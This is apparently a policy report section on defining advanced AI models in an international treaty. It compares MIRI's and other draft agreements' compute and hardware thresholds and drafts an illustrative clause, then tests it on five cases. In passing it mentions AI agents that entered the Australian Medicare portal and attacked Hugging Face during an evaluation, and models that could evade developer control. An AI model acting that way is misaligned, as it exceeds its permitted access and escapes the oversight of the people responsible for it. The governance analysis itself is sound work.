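*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by MIRI's governance team, is the most detailed of the drafts. It defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test for that, so the draft treats anyone who breaks its training limits without authorisation as trying to build superintelligence. The team would have preferred limits based on a model's capabilities, but thought nobody could confidently predict those before training.

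| | Miotti | Scholefield and colleagues | MIRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main aim | Prohibition, with regulation below the ban | Oversight, with power to pause development | Prohibition, with monitoring below the ban |
| Training limits in FLOP | 10^21 and 10^24 | Left to AI safety institutes | 10^22 and 10^24, with a separate ban on further training of existing models above 10^23 |
| Who changes the limits | An agency that states would still have to create | AI safety institutes | A technical body, subject to American and Chinese vetoes |

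In the 2026 conference version, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues point out that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. Both exceed the upper limit, so nobody could train either from scratch under the agreement. People could keep using existing models, and the technical body could allow larger training runs for purposes it considered safe, such as self-driving cars and medicine.

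MIRI also defines which hardware would need monitoring, namely any group of connected chips whose total speed or memory exceeds that of 16 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and together perform at most 1.58 × 10^16 operations a second in 16-bit format. At 40% of that speed, they would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, six months to reach 10^23 and 18 days to reach 10^22.

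The hardware limit therefore makes it impractical to train a large new model on unmonitored chips, but a group willing to spend up to six months could use them to break the ban on further training. Lowering the limit would close that loophole but cover more universities, since MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement compares 16 such chips to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory.

The rules for changing the limits also affect who will sign. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, gave the final decision to a majority of a 15-member council, which could have outvoted the United States or China. In the later version, the head of the technical body can still make an urgent change for 30 days, but either country can veto extending it. The veto makes the agreement more acceptable to both, but if training becomes more efficient and one of them refuses to lower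 the limits, the existing limits become less effective. MIRI's draft tries to slow this by restricting research on more efficient training.

### Reporting, oversight or prohibition

A definition can be too broad for one duty and about right for another. A duty is worth imposing on a group of models if the chance that one of them is dangerous, multiplied by the loss the duty would avert, exceeds the duty's cost.

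| Duty | Cost per model | Share of the loss it averts | Chance of danger that justifies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | 1 | 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Oversight | 100 | 30% | About 1 in 3,000 |
| Prohibition | 10,000 | 100% | 1 in 100 |

Banning a harmless model loses all the good it would have done, so a ban usually needs a narrower definition than a reporting rule. But if a ban is worthwhile at a 1 in 100 chance of harm, it is also worthwhile at 1 in 10,000 when the possible loss is 100 times larger. This is roughly why MIRI, which thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone, proposes to ban models far smaller than those the EU only supervises. Much of the dispute about the threshold is about how large and how likely the harm is.

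A ban also needs a way to end. Finke (2026) surveyed earlier treaties on arms and the environment in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* and found that none sets criteria for ending the whole agreement. Their exit clauses mostly cover withdrawal by a single state. For a compute cap, Finke recommends a five-year term, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it.

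Finke would let a state withdraw on four months' notice after an extraordinary event, because the fastest frontier data centre so far took about that long to build. Members could then respond before an outside state caught up. MIRI would require 12 months' notice, which gives the other parties more time to ensure that the departing state cannot build superintelligence.

Finke suggests that limits on dangerous capabilities might not need separate conditions for relaxing them, because such limits would describe the risk directly instead of using a proxy. This is only partly convincing, since a model that finds flaws in old software becomes less dangerous once companies have repaired the flaws, even though its capability is the same. Finke also acknowledges that nobody has specified capability levels in a way that would withstand deliberate evasion.

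### An illustrative clause

The clause below is an illustration, and no government or organisation has proposed it. Its aim is oversight, so developers of the models it covers would have to notify an authority before training, allow outside tests, protect the model weights, contain the models during tests and report serious incidents.

> 1. "Model" means a set of trained parameters and the architecture that applies them to an input. The duties begin when training begins, whether or not the developer plans to release the model.

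A definition that starts with training covers experimental models, such as the one behind the agent that entered the Australian Medicare portal. The objection is that harm usually comes from a whole system, including its tools and permissions. But rules for every system would also cover a vast number of ordinary businesses that only build on someone else's model.

> 2. A model is general-purpose if it passes, or its developer expects it to pass, the basic tests in Annex A in at least three of these areas: software, natural science, law and commerce, engineering, and operating a computer.

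A short list of areas avoids arguments over whether two similar tasks count as one, but it is still arbitrary. A model that was superb at software and at operating a computer, and poor at everything else, would be excellent at hacking but would not count as general-purpose.

> 3. A general-purpose model is an advanced AI model if, under the test conditions in Annex B, it can evade its developer's control, break into well-defended networks by itself, or substantially help someone cause mass casualties. Testers shall use the best tools and software reasonably available.

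This paragraph describes the harms that justify the treaty, and it still covers a model after a better one appears. The requirement to use good tools resembles the missile regime's focus on what a missile could do. But "substantially" needs a threshold, and states may not want to publish tests that describe how to make a weapon. A developer could also avoid the paragraph by not testing, so the clause needs a presumption.

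> 4. Parties shall presume that a general-purpose model is advanced if its training uses more than 10^25 operations in any number format. A developer may rebut this presumption for one year at a time with tests by an independent body. The Technical Committee may designate a model below this threshold as advanced if evidence shows that it meets paragraph 3.

A developer can calculate this number before training, and the phrase "in any number format" avoids the mistake in Miotti's draft. The figure comes from the EU and is a tenth or less of the one Stauffacher suggests. It can be fairly low because harmless models can be exempted. The Committee's power to designate smaller models follows the bank rules and the EU's Act.

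Developers will object that they cannot prove a negative. The one-year limit is a compromise, because testers can try again with better tools. The paragraph could also create a lot of work, because the number of models above this threshold keeps growing.

> 5. Any other model is an advanced AI model if it belongs to a class in Annex C, or if someone develops or modifies it in order to cause mass casualties.

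Annex C works like the schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its first entries might be models that can design toxins or make viruses more dangerous, and specialised hacking models like the one that paragraph 2 misses. Each entry would describe a function and set a test for it, because many biological tools use too little compute to be covered by any useful compute threshold. The second half of the paragraph is a general rule based on purpose, so that a new kind of weapon tool is not exempt just because the annex is out of date.

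Scientists could reasonably object that a broad entry would burden vaccine research, while a narrow one would be easy to design around. Under the purpose-based rule, investigators may find no evidence of intent until after an attack.

> 6. The developer shall complete the tests in paragraph 3 before publishing a model's weights, and publishing them does not remove any duty. A modified version of an advanced model is presumed advanced, and whoever publishes or sells it is responsible for the changes. If a developer deliberately trains a model on outputs collected from an advanced model, the advanced model's training compute counts towards the total in paragraph 4.

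Nobody can recall weights once they are published, so the tests have to come before publication. The word "deliberately" protects a company that trained on web pages without knowing that some of the text came from a model, but a dishonest company could also use it as an excuse. People publish many modified models, many of them only slightly different from the original, so small developers would complain about having to test each one. The Committee could exempt trivial changes, but very little training may be enough to remove a safeguard.

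> 7. These paragraphs apply to models that armed forces and other state bodies develop. A party may keep its military uses of a model secret, but not the fact that it is training one.

An army's model can escape from a test as easily as a company's. The paragraph leaves rules for battlefield use to the talks on autonomous weapons. Governments may still find it the hardest paragraph to accept, because even the existence of a training run can be a military secret. They could drop it to get a treaty sooner, but a company might then shift its riskiest work to defence contracts.

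> 8. A Technical Committee shall propose changes to the annexes and to the number in paragraph 4. A change binds all parties after 90 days if two-thirds of those voting approve it, including most of the parties that host developers of advanced AI models and most of those that do not. The Committee may make an urgent change for 30 days.

The double majority is adapted from the Montreal Protocol, and the urgent change is adapted from MIRI's draft. As under the Protocol, the Committee could not use this procedure to create new duties. If only the United States and China hosted such developers, "most" would mean both, so each would have a veto. Once a third country qualified, any two of the three could outvote the other. The United States and China might refuse to sign because they could lose their vetoes, but permanent vetoes would let either country keep an outdated number in force.

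### Applying the clause to five cases

| Case | Does the clause cover it? | Who has duties? |
|---|---|---|
| Leading closed model | Yes, under paragraph 4, from the start of training | Its developer |
| Distilled open model | Presumed covered under paragraphs 4 and 6 | The developer of the distilled model |
| Biological design model | Only if Annex C describes what it does, or someone builds it as a weapon | Its developer |
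| Image generator | No, because it is not general-purpose | Nobody under the treaty |
| Agent built on another firm's model | The model is covered, the agent is not | The model's developer |

The leading closed model is the easy case, provided that its developer is honest about how much compute it plans to use.

The distilled model could be the 30-billion-parameter one from the earlier example, which exceeds 10^25 FLOP only if the compute used to train the larger model is included. Paragraph 6 includes it, so the presumption applies. But if the developer collected the larger model's outputs through other people's accounts and denied doing so, the total would appear to be well below the threshold. The Committee would then have to discover the model's abilities itself, perhaps after thousands of people had downloaded it.

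A protein model like ESM3, at about 10^24 FLOP, would be well below the general threshold, so whether the instrument covers it would depend on the wording of Annex C. The clause could make developers test the next such model before publishing it, but it would not affect the copies of existing tools that people already have.

Leaving out the image generator is deliberate. Under the Commission's rough test, a large one probably counts as a general-purpose model in the EU, so its developer could have duties there but none under the treaty. Fake or abusive images can do serious harm, but not the kinds listed in paragraph 3. A government that wanted the treaty to cover manipulation across borders, as Strategic Foresight Group does, would consider the omission a mistake. The clause might still cover an image-generating model that could also write software, answer science questions and operate a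 computer, because of those other abilities.

The clause works worst for agents. Suppose a firm connects an advanced model to a bank's computers, writes the instructions and adds better software than the testers had. The firm did not train the model, so it has no duties under the treaty, although its product may be more capable than the model the regulator tested. The developer may not know the product exists. National law would have to regulate the firm, but this would not help a victim abroad if the firm's own country is lax.

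The same problem arises if the firm connects the model to several biological tools, each too weak to fall under Annex C. Testers could try common combinations, but there are too many possible combinations to try them all.

Another weakness is that the clause classifies a model once, however many copies its developer runs. A group of agents may do things that a single copy in a test cannot, and about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents took part in the evaluation that led to the attack on Hugging Face. Annex B could require tests with large groups of agents, but these would be expensive and would need careful containment.

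The clause also depends on somebody knowing that a model exists. If a government trained one in secret, inspectors would have nothing to compare with paragraph 4. They would have to look for chips, electricity use and data centres. So a treaty that covered military models would probably need a hardware definition like MIRI's as well as a definition of the models.
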